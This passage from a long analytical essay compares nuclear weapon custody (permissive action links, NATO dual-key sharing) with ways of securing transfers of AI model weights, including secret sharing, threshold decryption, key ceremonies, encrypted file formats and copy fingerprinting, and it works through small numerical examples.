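| Category C | 6 digits | 1 million | A longer code, with a lockout after too many wrong tries |
| Category D | 6 digits | 1 million | Several codes in one weapon, for unlocking groups of weapons, for training and for disabling |
| Category F | 12 digits | 1 trillion | A much longer code; repeated wrong entries disable the weapon |

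A thief who tried one four-digit code every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 in under 28 hours. If the lock shut down after five wrong tries (the actual limit is secret), the thief's chance of success would fall to 1 in 2,000 with four digits and 1 in 200,000 with six. The limit on tries therefore provides most of the security, so a short code that an officer can copy down correctly under pressure is good enough.

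An encrypted file cannot limit how many keys someone tries. Anyone who copies it can try keys on as many computers as they can afford, and if one copy became unusable, they could switch to another. The key must therefore be too long to guess, and a 256-bit key easily is. A lockout is useful when a person unlocks the key with a short password or PIN, provided that a tamper-resistant device holds the key and counts the tries.

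Recoding also works less well for model weights than for bombs. When a custodian changes a bomb's code, the old code stops working, because there is only one bomb. An engineer can re-encrypt a weight file under a new key, but the old key will still open any earlier copy somebody kept, so changing the key helps only if the owner knows where all the copies are.

Category D introduced codes for different purposes, which may be the most useful idea for model weights. A single message can unlock one group of weapons and leave the rest locked, and a training code gives crews a realistic response without unlocking anything. A company could encrypt each copy of a model under a different key, so that approving one laboratory's copy would not approve another's. It could also give the host's staff a small, harmless model to rehearse the procedure with.

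### Why the lock belongs inside

A lock built into a bomb keeps it from working even after a thief cuts the case open, whereas a thief who cuts open a safe gets a working bomb. Because the lock stays with the bomb, it also keeps working after the host has moved the weapon to another building or overpowered the guards.

A technician who can find the lock inside a weapon can bypass it by running a wire round it. Agnew's 1961 proposal put the part that recognised the code deep in the weapon, connected by cable to an accessible socket, so that bypassing it meant taking the bomb apart and putting it back together. That same year, engineers at the Livermore laboratory began work on a weapon that would ruin itself if anyone interfered with the lock, and by 1964 they had shown that this was possible. Later weapons have a protective skin, and piercing it causes damage that only the weapons plant can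 repair. The designers believed that even thieves with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set off such a weapon without the code.

Agnew was less sure. In 2005 he said that people with real access and enough time could bypass the devices, however clever they were. But an attacker who has stolen one bomb has only one chance to bypass its device, and the owner is presumably looking for the bomb. A PAL is probably valuable mostly because it delays the attacker.

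Wiesner's interim measures show how much weaker an outside lock is than one built into the weapon. Some bombs could not easily take the new switch, so he proposed putting a combination-locked cover over the socket for the arming plug, a part the weapon needed in order to work. Custodians would also keep the plugs in safes designed to destroy their contents, so that security did not depend on the cover alone. For the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for front-line infantry, he had no suitable hardware.

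The locks and metal cases at Los Alamos secured the container. Encryption is more like a permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock built into the weapon itself, and is better in one respect because there is no working mechanism behind the lock for a thief to wire up. An article on War on the Rocks, a national security website, describes PALs as intended to keep weapons safe in transit and storage. A PAL stops restraining anyone once it has received its code, and encryption likewise stops protecting the weights once a machine decrypts them. But a laboratory needs its model unlocked every day, whereas a bomber crew needs its weapon unlocked for one flight.

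### What "dual key" has meant

People use "dual key" for several arrangements, some of which give much less protection than others.

Between 1959 and 1963 the Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor missiles from bases in eastern England under a system that used two metal keys. A British officer's key started the launch sequence, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Under the procedure, neither government could fire a missile alone. But both keys were on a British base, among British troops, and nothing in the missile would have stopped a Briton who had taken the American key from using it. Each government therefore had a veto only as long as both respected the system.

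Ownership of the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey was also divided. The host country owned the missile, the United States kept the warhead, and an American officer had to enable it. Loeber dates the first delivery of PAL hardware, for the Jupiters, to 1961. The hardware had evidently not been installed by May 1962, when Wiesner still listed the Jupiter warheads as work to be done. During the Cuban missile crisis that October, the missiles in Turkey apparently had no PALs. On Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission, an order that a reliable lock would have made unnecessary.

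Today the United States keeps the bombs and the codes, and the ally supplies the aircraft. An estimated 125 to 130 American B61 bombs were in Europe in 2025, and local pilots in Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands train to deliver some of them. The ally has no physical second key, so its only veto is to refuse to fly. Turkey controls the land around the vaults at Incirlik, but its veto is weaker still because no Turkish unit currently has the delivery role.

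In July 2016, after a failed coup, Turkish authorities arrested the Turkish commander of Incirlik, a base where the United States kept dozens of hydrogen bombs, and cut off its outside power for several days. The bombs stayed where they were, and nobody is known to have tried to take them, so the episode did not test their locks. But with the base's commander under arrest, the American government had good reason to be glad the bombs were locked.

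Some allies had only a promise that Washington would consult them. A collection of documents from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, shows that British prime ministers repeatedly sought written understandings about decisions to use nuclear weapons, and had them reaffirmed whenever either country changed leaders. American officials wanted to keep the wording loose to preserve their freedom of action, and secret so that other Europeans would not ask for the same. Such a promise has diplomatic value, but it can't stop a launch. From what is public, OpenAI's promised review of use cases at Los Alamos looks more like a promise to consult than like a key.

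### How a custodial unit releases a bomb

An American unit called a munitions support squadron guards and maintains the bombs on each base where an ally would deliver them. The detailed procedures for a release are secret, but the outline is public.

1. The allies consult. NATO's stated policy is that a nuclear mission needs political approval from its Nuclear Planning Group, and authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister.
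2. The president's order travels down the American chain of command to the custodial squadron. The means of unlocking the weapon also come through American channels.
3. A separate order goes through NATO's commanders to the allied air wing. The host government has to let its pilots carry it out.
4. The American custodians check that their message is genuine by comparing it with codes they already hold. No custodian does this alone.
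5. The custodians open the vault, which is set into the floor of an aircraft shelter, and the allied ground crew loads the bomb under their supervision.
6. The PAL receives its code, which makes arming possible.
7. The custodians release the bomb to the allied crew, and the pilot takes off.

If an ally storms the vault after step 3, the bomb it seizes is still locked. If the United States sends the code but the host government objects, the bomb stays on the ground unless the Americans bring their own aircraft. Each government controls something the other needs, and their orders travel separately until they reach people at the base who report to different governments. The arrangement governs the decision to release the weapon, but once the aircraft has left, the United States has given up physical control and depends on the pilot.

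### The same arrangement for weights

Each part of nuclear sharing has a rough counterpart in a transfer of weights.

| Nuclear sharing | Transfer of weights |
|---|---|
| Owner: the United States | The company that trained the model, or a government that controls its export |
| Host: the allied government and its air force | The receiving government or laboratory |
| Aircraft, supplied by the host | Computers, supplied by the host |
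| PAL inside the bomb | Encryption on the journey; afterwards, hardware that decrypts the weights only inside itself and only with permission |
| PAL code | The data key, or a signed permission that releases it |
| Custodial squadron | Engineers at the host's site who work for the owner |
| Two chains of command | Separate approval from owner and host before loading, and before any change of machine, network or purpose |

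Suppose an American company supplies a model to an allied government. The weights arrive on encrypted drives, and the company's custodians keep the key in a tamper-resistant device at the host government's data centre. The host's minister authorises loading through the host's officials, and the company authorises it through its custodians, perhaps with the US government's agreement. Once both approvals arrive, the device releases the key only to the agreed machine.

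If a model runs for a year, consenting once is not enough. The permission could expire every day or every week, and the machine would clear the weights from its memory unless both sides renewed the permission. This resembles relocking a bomb after an alert, and it would let the owner withdraw without sending anyone to collect a drive. It depends on hardware that the host's administrators can't open or trick. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple proposed something similar, a processor that checks how an AI chip is being used, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. If such hardware can be made to work, it would be much closer to a PAL than encryption alone is.

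The custodial team is easier to provide. OpenAI's researchers with security clearances already advise Los Alamos on safety. To act as custodians, they would need control of the key, the right to inspect the machines, and a way to contact the company that the laboratory could not block. They would also need instructions for when the laboratory's orders conflict with the company's. American nuclear custodians in Belgium know whose orders to follow. An OpenAI employee inside an American weapons laboratory is in a weaker position, being subject to American law and dependent on an American clearance. The nuclear precedent therefore fits a transfer between two countries better than one between a company and its own government.

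Hosts will object that the supplier could cut off their access. When the United States considered offering PAL technology to Pakistan, Pakistani officials feared that it might contain a hidden switch that would let the Americans disable their weapons. A government that relied on a foreign model would have the same worry about a permission that expires every week. NATO's hosts tolerate American control partly because they already depend on the United States for their defence. A country that wants a model to reduce its dependence would find the lock hard to accept, and might prefer a weaker model that it controls fully.

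### Joint custody by several states

NATO once considered sharing control of nuclear weapons among more than two governments. The Multilateral Force, an American proposal of the early 1960s, would have put 200 Polaris missiles on 25 surface ships, each with a crew drawn from several countries. The mixed crews would have made it hard for any one nation to seize a ship, but deciding who could fire the missiles was harder. The United States wanted to keep a veto, while some supporters hoped that a European majority might one day decide without it. The allies never settled this, and the plan lapsed in the mid-1960s.

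Proposals for multinational control of advanced AI differ on whether one institution or several should develop it. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, proposes a single highly secure, safety-focused institution, collectively supported by its member states, with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. The members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Hadshar, looks to the consortium that built the first global satellite network, which the United States led but in which other countries had a real stake. Yoshua Bengio's essay *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) favours a network of independent laboratories in several countries, partly so that no single one could misuse a powerful system unopposed. His safeguard requires several holders, whereas a dual key restrains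 the holder of one shared asset.

These proposals are mainly about who should build and govern advanced AI. Dividing the keys is a further step, and the number of keys required to unlock a model affects who has power over it. If five member states hold one key each and all five are needed, a single hostile or paralysed government can keep the model locked. If any three keys are enough, three members could unlock it over the objections of the state whose company built it, so that state would probably never agree to join.

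Intelsat's early voting rules could be a model for a compromise. The United States began with about 61 percent of the votes, and important decisions needed at least 12.5 points more than the largest member's share, or 73.5 percent. Neither the United States nor the other members, who held 39 percent between them, could make these decisions alone. A similar rule for weights would always require the American key, plus enough allied keys to reach an agreed total. Washington would keep the veto it wanted for the Multilateral Force, and the allies would gain a veto they could exercise together.

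The members would still have to decide where to put the computers. If the computers were in the United States, the government with the indispensable key would also possess the machines, and the allies' keys would be only as reliable as the hardware that enforced them. Nuclear sharing instead keeps the bombs on the territory of the country that lacks the code. A consortium that followed this example would run the model in, say, the Netherlands, with guards from several members, and the United States would have to accept keeping its most valuable software in another country.

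## The case for splitting the encryption key

Five member states can share control of one model more easily with encryption than with physical locks. An engineer can split the key to an encrypted file into shares, one for each state, so that any group with fewer than the required number of shares learns nothing about the key. A host can overpower the guards at its own site or order them to leave, but it cannot use force there to obtain a share kept in a safe on another continent.

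Pedersen distinguishes two-person control built into locks or software from control that depends on people following a procedure. Control by couriers, witnesses and guards is mostly procedural. A divided key is built in, so it works even when nobody is paying attention, as long as the file stays encrypted.

### Half a combination each

Some early American nuclear weapons had mechanical locks with five-number combinations, which the army could divide between two people. One knew the first three numbers and the other knew the last three, so both knew the middle number but neither could open the lock alone.

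Suppose each number had 100 possible values. A stranger would have to search 100^5, or 10 billion, combinations, while either custodian, missing two numbers, would have to search 100^2, or 10,000. At ten seconds a try, a full search could take the stranger about 3,200 years and the custodian little more than a day. On the four-digit locks that followed, each custodian held two digits and could find the other two in at most 100 guesses.

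There is no limit on wrong guesses at an encrypted file's key, so each piece of the key must be too long to guess. Cutting a 256-bit key in half would still be safe, because each holder would be missing 128 bits and nobody can try 2^128 keys. But if the key were cut into eight 32-bit pieces, seven holders acting together would have only about 4.3 billion possibilities left, which an ordinary laptop can try in minutes.

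Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* (2020), a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, makes a related objection. If one of two holders might be corrupt, each half must be as long as a safe code would be on its own, which doubles the length of the whole code. From the late 1970s, American planners also worried that a Soviet strike on Washington could leave the arsenal intact but nobody able to unlock it, so they wanted various combinations of surviving officers to be able to unlock it together. According to Anderson, this problem helped inspire the mathematics of secret sharing.

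### Shamir's scheme

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they need 462 locks, one for each possible group of five, none of whom has its key. Each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Shamir's method gives each scientist a single number instead.

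It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while one point does not. Take a secret between 0 and 16, say 5, which any two of three keyholders should be able to recover. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. Whoever sets up the scheme, known as the dealer, draws a random number from 0 to 16, say 9, and uses it as the slope of a line:

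f(x) = 5 + 9x (mod 17)

The secret is the value at x = 0. The dealer gives each keyholder the value at another point:

- at x = 1, 5 + 9 = 14;
- at x = 2, 5 + 18 = 23, which leaves 6;
- at x = 3, 5 + 27 = 32, which leaves 15.

The dealer then destroys the secret and the slope. To recover the secret, the first two keyholders compare their shares. The value goes from 14 at x = 1 to 6 at x = 2, a change of −8, which is the same as 9 modulo 17. Going back one step from x = 1 gives the secret, 14 − 9 = 5.

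The keyholders at x = 1 and x = 3 can also recover the secret. Their values differ by 1 over two steps, so the slope is 1 divided by 2. Modulo 17, dividing by 2 means multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 1. The slope is therefore 9 again, and the secret is 5.

A single keyholder cannot work out the secret. The one with 14 knows only that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 14. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 14. A secret of 1 goes with a slope of 13, and so on down to a secret of 14 with a slope of 0. A secret of 15 goes with a slope of 16, and a secret of 16 with a slope of 15. Every possible secret fits exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to draw any slope, so the keyholder knows no more about the secret than someone without a share, and a faster computer would not help.

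This proof depends on details that a careless programmer could get wrong. If the dealer excluded a slope of 0 because a flat line looked unsafe, the keyholder with 14 could rule out 14 as the secret. Without the remainders, the share at x = 2 would be 23. That is the secret plus an even number, so its holder would know that the secret was odd.

To require k keyholders instead of two, the dealer replaces the line with a curve that takes k points to determine:

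f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p)

Here s is the secret, p is a prime number larger than both the secret and the number of keyholders, and the dealer draws each coefficient a at random from 0 to p − 1. Keyholder i receives f(i). Any k keyholders, with shares y₁ to yₖ at the points x₁ to xₖ, recover the secret by weighting the shares and adding them up:

s = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₖyₖ (mod p)

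The weight wⱼ is the product of the fractions xₘ / (xₘ − xⱼ), one for each of the other shares m. For the shares at x = 1 and x = 2, the weights are 2/(2 − 1) = 2 and 1/(1 − 2) = −1. The formula gives 2 × 14 − 6 = 22, which again leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 17. For a 256-bit data key, the dealer can choose a prime above 2^256 or cut the key into shorter blocks and split each block into shares separately.

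If any two of three shares can rebuild the key, it survives the loss of one share and the theft of another. The dealer can also add a fourth keyholder, who would receive 7 (the value at x = 4), without changing the existing shares.

Shares can also expire, which is useful if a transfer takes a long time. The dealer draws a new line with the same secret, say 5 + 3x, and replaces the shares with 8, 11 and 14. A thief who stole the old share at x = 1 and later steals the new one at x = 2 will compute the wrong secret, 0. Shamir thought frequent changes of this kind could greatly improve security. Changing the shares doesn't help against anyone who already has two from the same line, and the keyholders must destroy the old ones.

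### Why split the key and not the weights

A company could split the weights themselves the same way, but the shares would be very large. Karnin, Greene and Hellman (1983) proved in *On Secret Sharing Systems* that each share must contain at least as much information as the secret, because k − 1 keyholders know nothing about the secret and one more share lets them recover all of it. Splitting a terabyte of weights among three people takes about 3 terabytes. Splitting only the 32-byte data key takes 96 bytes, plus one encrypted copy of the weights that everyone can use.

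If there are two holders and both must take part, a random mask is a simpler way to split the weights. The company fills one drive with a terabyte of random numbers, adds them to the weights byte by byte, modulo 256, and stores the result on a second drive. For example, if a byte of the weights is 200 and the random byte is 77, the sum is 277, which is 21 modulo 256. The first drive stores 77 and the second stores 21. Each drive alone contains only random bytes, but subtracting the first from the second, again modulo 256, restores the weights.

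The advantage of this over encryption is that no future discovery in mathematics could expose a single stolen drive. But the company has to generate 8 trillion random bits, ship two large drives, and start again if either is lost. It must also never use the same mask twice. If it masked a later version of the model with the same numbers, a thief with both masked files could subtract them and see how every weight had changed. Frontier models go out of date within a few years, so protection that lasts for centuries is probably not worth the trouble, and a data key is more practical.

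Another approach is to withhold a small but essential part of the model. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) sets the most important weights to zero and treats their original values as the key. Without the key, an image classifier scored 1.02 percent on a test with 100 categories, where guessing would score 1 percent. The owner can also update the model by changing only the withheld weights, so the rest would not have to be sent again.

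Wang and colleagues state that this is not a key in the cryptographic sense. They tested it on image and language models far smaller than a frontier system. In their tests, unauthorised users still got 76 to 93 percent accuracy from models protected by earlier locks of this type. For a transfer, encrypting the whole file is safer and requires few resources. Withholding weights may be more useful as a further obstacle if a copy leaks after delivery.

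### When the shares come together

Secret sharing protects a key while nobody is using it. To decrypt the file, the keyholders have to rebuild the key somewhere, and whoever controls that place could keep a copy of the key. Shamir describes a device for signing company cheques that takes shares from any three executives, rebuilds the signing key, uses it and destroys it. He points out that the device needs no protection against inspection between uses because it holds no secrets then. But someone could alter it beforehand to save the key without the executives noticing.

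Karnin and colleagues also considered keyholders who cheat. In the example modulo 17, if the keyholder at x = 2 submits 7 instead of 6, the formula gives 4 instead of 5. The file won't open, and nobody can tell who was at fault. They suggested using one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, to detect tampering. The dealer can publish the function's output for each share at the start, and a false share's output will not match.

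If the machine that would rebuild the key is untrustworthy, the key holders can rebuild it inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores and uses keys without revealing them. The HSM combines the shares and uses the rebuilt key to decrypt the file or a smaller key. If someone drills into the HSM, sensors trigger it to erase its memory.

Much of this technology comes from nuclear weapons work. Anderson describes control devices aboard airborne command posts that were designed to destroy themselves. Tests showed that chip fragments a millimetre across survived the explosion, so engineers rewrote the software to store each key as two components more than a millimetre apart, which kept any single fragment from holding both.

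Cryptographers can also use threshold decryption, in which the keyholders never bring their shares together. Each keyholder uses their share to compute a partial result from the encrypted message, and the partial results are combined to decrypt it. The shares 14, 6 and 15 can serve as an example in the encryption scheme Taher Elgamal published in 1985.

This time the arithmetic is modulo 103, with powers of 9, which repeat every 17 steps. The private key is 5, which the keyholders have already shared out. The public key is 9^5, which leaves 30, and anyone may know it. To lock a data key of 50, the sender proceeds as follows:

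1. Draw a random number, say 3, and compute 9^3, which leaves 8.
2. Compute 30^3, which leaves 14, and multiply it by the data key: 50 × 14 = 700, which leaves 82.
3. Send the pair 8 and 82.

Working modulo 103, the keyholder with share 14 computes 8^14 = 34, and the keyholder with share 6 computes 8^6 = 9. They send these results to the recipient and keep their shares. The recipient combines the results using the same weights as before, 2 and −1, as exponents, so 34^2 divided by 9 gives 14. Dividing 82 by 14 then gives the data key, 50, without anyone reconstructing the private key, 5.

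The private key does not have to exist in one place, even when it is created. Each keyholder can generate a secret and split it into shares, one for each keyholder. Each then adds up the shares they receive to get their share of the private key. The private key is the sum of all the secrets, and nobody knows that sum.

Threshold decryption protects the private key, which the institutions can use for many transfers, better than it protects the data key. Each file's data key still appears on the machine that combines the partial results. A keyholder can agree to open one file without agreeing to open any other, because a partial result works only for the message it was computed from. But a large quantum computer could break Elgamal's scheme, while no computer could break Shamir's. For a single transfer, Shamir's scheme and a good HSM are probably enough. Threshold decryption makes more sense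 when a company expects to send a new model every few months.

### The internet's key ceremony

Organisations that depend on one key usually create and use it in a ceremony, a scripted meeting with witnesses. The best-documented ceremonies protect the domain name system (DNS), which turns website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures on DNS answers stop a forger from sending a bank's customers to a fake site. These signatures depend on one another in a chain that ends at a single key, the root key signing key.

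ICANN, which coordinates the system, calls this key the trust anchor in *Inside the Room* (2026). Its technical arm usually holds four ceremonies a year, with trusted representatives of the wider internet community taking part, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*.

A month or two before a key signing ceremony, the company Verisign prepares a file of the public keys that need signatures for the next quarter and sends it to IANA. The file divides the quarter into nine ten-day slots, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). At the ceremony, at least three of the site's seven outside crypto officers bring keys to the safe deposit boxes that hold the credentials for activating a hardware security module. The module then signs the file without anyone in the room seeing the root key.

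IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) records the ceremony held in El Segundo, California, on 12 August 2026. The agenda included signing and destroying two old hardware security modules (HSMs). IANA kept the next day free in case of problems, broadcast the ceremony live and posted audit footage separately.

Small departures from the script are normal. A crypto officer writing for LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, reported that the 57th ceremony was the first in two years without any. The witnesses are there partly to make sure someone notices and records these departures.

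These procedures also make it possible to replace the key. In *Key change*, Branscombe (2026) expected most people not to notice the replacement planned for that autumn. According to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, ICANN made the switch on 11 October 2026 as planned but received reports that some systems had been affected. The old key remains valid until its revocation, due on 11 January 2027.

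A ceremony for weights could copy the script, the outside witnesses, the destruction of old equipment, and the practice of preparing a quarter's worth of short-lived approvals at one meeting. It would have to omit the live broadcast. The last step would also be harder, because a transfer of weights ends with somebody receiving a readable model. The root key only signs information that is already public, so it never has to leave the HSM.

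### A complete transfer

Suppose a company is sending a model to a government laboratory, and each institution appoints three keyholders. Opening the file should require two keyholders from each institution. A simple threshold of four out of six would not ensure this, because three keyholders from one institution could open the file with just one from the other. Six of the 15 possible groups of four have this three-to-one split.

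Anderson describes a scheme in which two cabinet ministers, three generals, or one minister and two generals can unlock a weapon. This lets the generals act without any minister, whereas a transfer needs a rule that requires both sides to take part. To enforce that rule, the dealer first splits the key into two masked halves, both of which are needed to recover it, and then divides each half into shares for a different institution's keyholders.

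The following protocol combines standard methods. It assumes that the same pairs of people who guard the drives also witness each step.

1. **Register the keyholders.** Each keyholder receives a small device that creates its own pair of encryption keys, one public and one private. The institutions exchange the public keys in person. This prevents an impostor from collecting a share by email, but it doesn't make any keyholder honest.

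2. **Encrypt the weights.** An HSM at the company generates the data key and encrypts the file. At 100 megabytes a second, a terabyte takes a little under three hours, which is acceptable for a rare event. A faster server could do it sooner, but the key would then be in the server's memory. This does nothing about a readable copy that an engineer made before this step.

3. **Hash both versions.** The company's pair signs the hashes of the readable and encrypted files and sends them to the laboratory by another route. This exposes a damaged or substituted file, but not an extra copy.

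4. **Split the key.** The HSM draws a random number as long as the data key and subtracts it from the key, which gives two masked halves. With the small numbers used earlier, a key of 5 could become 12 and 10, which add up to 22 and leave 5 modulo 17. The HSM shares one half among the company's three keyholders and the other among the laboratory's, so that any two at each institution can rebuild their half. It encrypts each share for its holder's device, records fingerprints of all six and erases the key. No one person, and no one institution, can now open the encrypted file. The company still has the original weights, though, and a rigged HSM could have kept the key.

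5. **Ship the file and the shares separately.** A courier from each institution travels with the drives. The laboratory's shares go by a different route, and the company's stay at home. Anyone who takes the drives can delay the transfer but not read the weights, and the company can simply make another encrypted copy with a new key. Until the original is gone, losing shares is an inconvenience, so a transfer can afford a stricter threshold than an archive can.

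6. **Verify the delivery.** The pair at the laboratory checks the seals and the hash of the encrypted file, and confirms which HSM and which computer will receive the key. This catches a substituted drive or a wrong destination, provided that they really do it. In 2007 the US Air Force flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana by mistake after one group after another had skipped or botched its check, each presumably relying on the others. Each checker should therefore have to enter a result that nobody else can supply.

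7. **Release the key.** Two keyholders from each institution approve, and their devices encrypt their shares for the laboratory's HSM alone. The HSM checks the shares against the recorded fingerprints, rebuilds the key and decrypts the file, and the pair compares the result with the hash of the readable version. The laboratory can't open the file early, and two corrupt company keyholders can't open a diverted drive. Four people conspiring across both institutions could do either. Once the weights are readable, the split key no longer protects them, unless the HSM releases the key only to hardware that can prove what it is running.

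8. **Log every step.** Both participants sign each entry, which includes a hash of the previous entry, and each institution keeps a copy. Nobody can then quietly rewrite the history, but the log will not mention anything that people did out of its sight.

The laboratory's HSM is a difficult part of this protocol because the company has to trust a device in somebody else's building. Arms control negotiators faced the same problem with seismic sensors for monitoring a nuclear test ban. If one country built the sensors, the other would suspect hidden functions. According to Anderson, one proposal was for the builder to supply several sensors and let the other side choose some to take apart. Another requirement was that each sensor generate its keys only after both sides had sealed it. Similarly, the company could buy ten HSMs, the laboratory could dismantle any five, and they could seal one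 of the rest together before it created any keys. Supplying a rigged device would then be risky, though the inspection can't rule out a flaw that neither side knows how to find.

Combining shares by addition also needs care. Banks manage cash machine keys this way, and Anderson warns that it opened those systems to attack. A person who supplies one share can change the resulting key by a known amount, which sometimes lets them trick the device. Checking every share against its fingerprint, as in step 7, should prevent this here.

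### Encrypted file formats for weights

Software for encrypting weights already exists. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends Safetensors, a popular format for storing models. A Safetensors file has a header that lists each table of weights and its position, followed by the weights. CryptoTensors encrypts each table with its own random key, then encrypts those keys with one master key and stores the encrypted keys in the header. A program can therefore decrypt one part of a model without decrypting the rest.

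The file also contains rules about who may open it and on what kind of machine. A digital signature on the header reveals any tampering with those rules. To load the model, a program requests the master key from a separate service, called a key broker, which checks the rules and then releases or withholds the key. Zhu and colleagues tested the format with two widely used tools for running models, Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM.

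AES-GCM, one of the encryption methods they suggest, hides the contents and detects tampering. Anderson describes it as a spin-off from research on authentication codes driven by nuclear command and control.

The header stays readable so that existing tools can use it. This is convenient for most models, but it would also show a thief the name and dimensions of every table, which is a problem for a company that keeps its model's design secret. For a transfer between institutions, the company could encrypt the entire file again and remove that outer layer on arrival.

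Zhu and colleagues also mention encryption in Intel's OpenVINO, Microsoft's Windows ML and Tensorizer, a tool from the cloud company CoreWeave. They think the first two are too closely tied to particular software and that Tensorizer's key management is limited. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a catalogue of security controls, recommends encrypting the weights of deployed models in storage and in transit, preferably with hardware support. Its controls for deployed weights do not include splitting the key.

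None of these descriptions includes a threshold key. CryptoTensors has a single master key, assumes that the broker is trustworthy, and leaves it to others to protect the broker and distribute keys. Some company may well have built a threshold system for its weights, since such keys are already common in cryptocurrency, where a firm can require approval from any two of its vice-presidents to open a wallet. Adding a threshold key to CryptoTensors would mean that the broker had to collect shares from two keyholders at each institution before it could rebuild the master key, but the file format and the encrypted weights could stay the same.

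## The case against: weights can be copied and bombs cannot

However many people share the decryption key, the weights are readable once someone runs the model after a transfer, and readable weights can be copied. Nuclear custodians never had this problem, because opening a vault did not create more bombs. Several critics of comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons think this difference is too large for nuclear custody methods to work for model weights.

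### What the critics have argued

Most of these critics argued against an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites to check that states aren't diverting material to weapons. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, pointed out that inspectors can detect even tiny traces of plutonium or enriched uranium, and that nobody can build a bomb without such materials. They thought AI would be difficult, if not impossible, to contain because it is intangible. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, thought governments might control who builds the most advanced models but would find it nearly impossible to stop finished models from spreading. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, likens the nuclear regime to an export cartel, which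 works only if its members control something unavailable elsewhere.

Some people who favour the comparison concede the point about weights. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Sastry and colleagues argue for controlling AI chips somewhat as governments control uranium, but accept that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

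Afina, Lewis, Klyman and Piliero were writing about AI spreading around the world, not about guarded transfers. Klyman and Piliero even mention PALs with approval, as a safety technology that rivals could share. The case against custody during a transfer is therefore partly a reconstruction. These critics' premise is that software is very hard to contain, and most of what follows about counting, locking and recalling weights is an inference from it.

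### One bomb and any number of files

A stolen bomb is missing from storage, though its custodians don't always notice quickly. In 2007, six warheads were mistakenly flown to Louisiana, and a ground crew found them still on the aircraft about 36 hours after they had left storage. Klyman and Piliero note that people can fairly easily spot reactors, fuel and centrifuges crossing a border. Copying a file, however, leaves the original on the server with the same hash, so there is nothing missing to look for.

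The size of the file partly makes up for this. A spy can photograph a key or a password in a second, but copying a terabyte over a cable or onto a drive takes minutes at best and gives monitoring software something to detect. Weights are therefore easier to guard than most secrets that fit in a file, provided that somebody limits and monitors the connections.

Inspectors can also count warheads, as American and Russian inspectors did under the New START treaty when they visited each other's bases and checked missiles they had picked. A count of weight files gives only a minimum, because it leaves out undisclosed copies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) draws a similar contrast between weights and chips. Inspectors can count chips and check their identifiers. They may also find it easy to confirm that a data centre is secure enough to prevent chip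 theft, but harder to confirm the much higher security that weights need.

When a PAL disables a bomb, nobody can use it, but a company that wiped the host's machines in a crisis would not stop the host from using the model if the host had another copy.

A crew uses a bomb once, but the processors running a model use its weights for every word or part of a word it produces, so there is no convenient time to lock them away. Special hardware might keep the weights hidden even while the model runs, which is probably the most important reply to the sceptics.

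A bomb also does only one thing, so the governments that release it know what they are agreeing to. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the journalist Derek Thompson that AI is like a factory turning out cars, animals and nuclear weapons at once. Klyman and Piliero give the similar example of a system that helps scientists find new drugs but could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins. When two institutions consent to loading a model, they agree to a year of uses that neither can list in advance.

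The last difference is that someone who steals a single copy of a model can duplicate it and supply the whole world, which a bomb thief cannot do. Suppose ten institutions each hold a copy for three years, and each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking per year. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26 percent. Each transfer to another holder raises that chance, however well the other holders behave.

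But if better custody procedures cut each copy's yearly chance of leaking to 0.1 percent, the same calculation shows the chance of any leak over the three years falls to about 3 percent. That would be a large gain, even though a leak would still be permanent. Nuclear locks were never perfect either, and custody can be worthwhile if it deters some thieves and delays others.

The permanence of a leak can also be a reason for stricter custody. NPSGlobal's *The Blind Spot in AI Governance* starts from much the same fact as the sceptics, that published weights have no "kill switch", but concludes that governments should protect weights as the "fissile core" of AI. Hatz defends the nuclear comparison by arguing that it is useful to discover that a successful nuclear policy won't work for AI. Stock checks would be an example of such a policy, because they can't find a hidden copy of a model.

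### Marking each copy

A company that can't count the copies of its model can at least make them distinguishable by fingerprinting them. Before a transfer, it changes some of the weights in a different pattern for each recipient, by too little to affect the model's answers. If the model later turns up on a public site, the company can work out whose copy it was.

In a simple version, the company secretly picks a million weights. For each recipient, it randomly marks each of these weights plus or minus, then raises those marked plus by a tiny amount d and lowers those marked minus by d. To test a leaked file, the company subtracts its original weights from the leaked ones, multiplies each difference by the recipient's sign for that weight, and adds up the results. For the recipient whose copy leaked, every product is +d, so the total is 1,000,000d.

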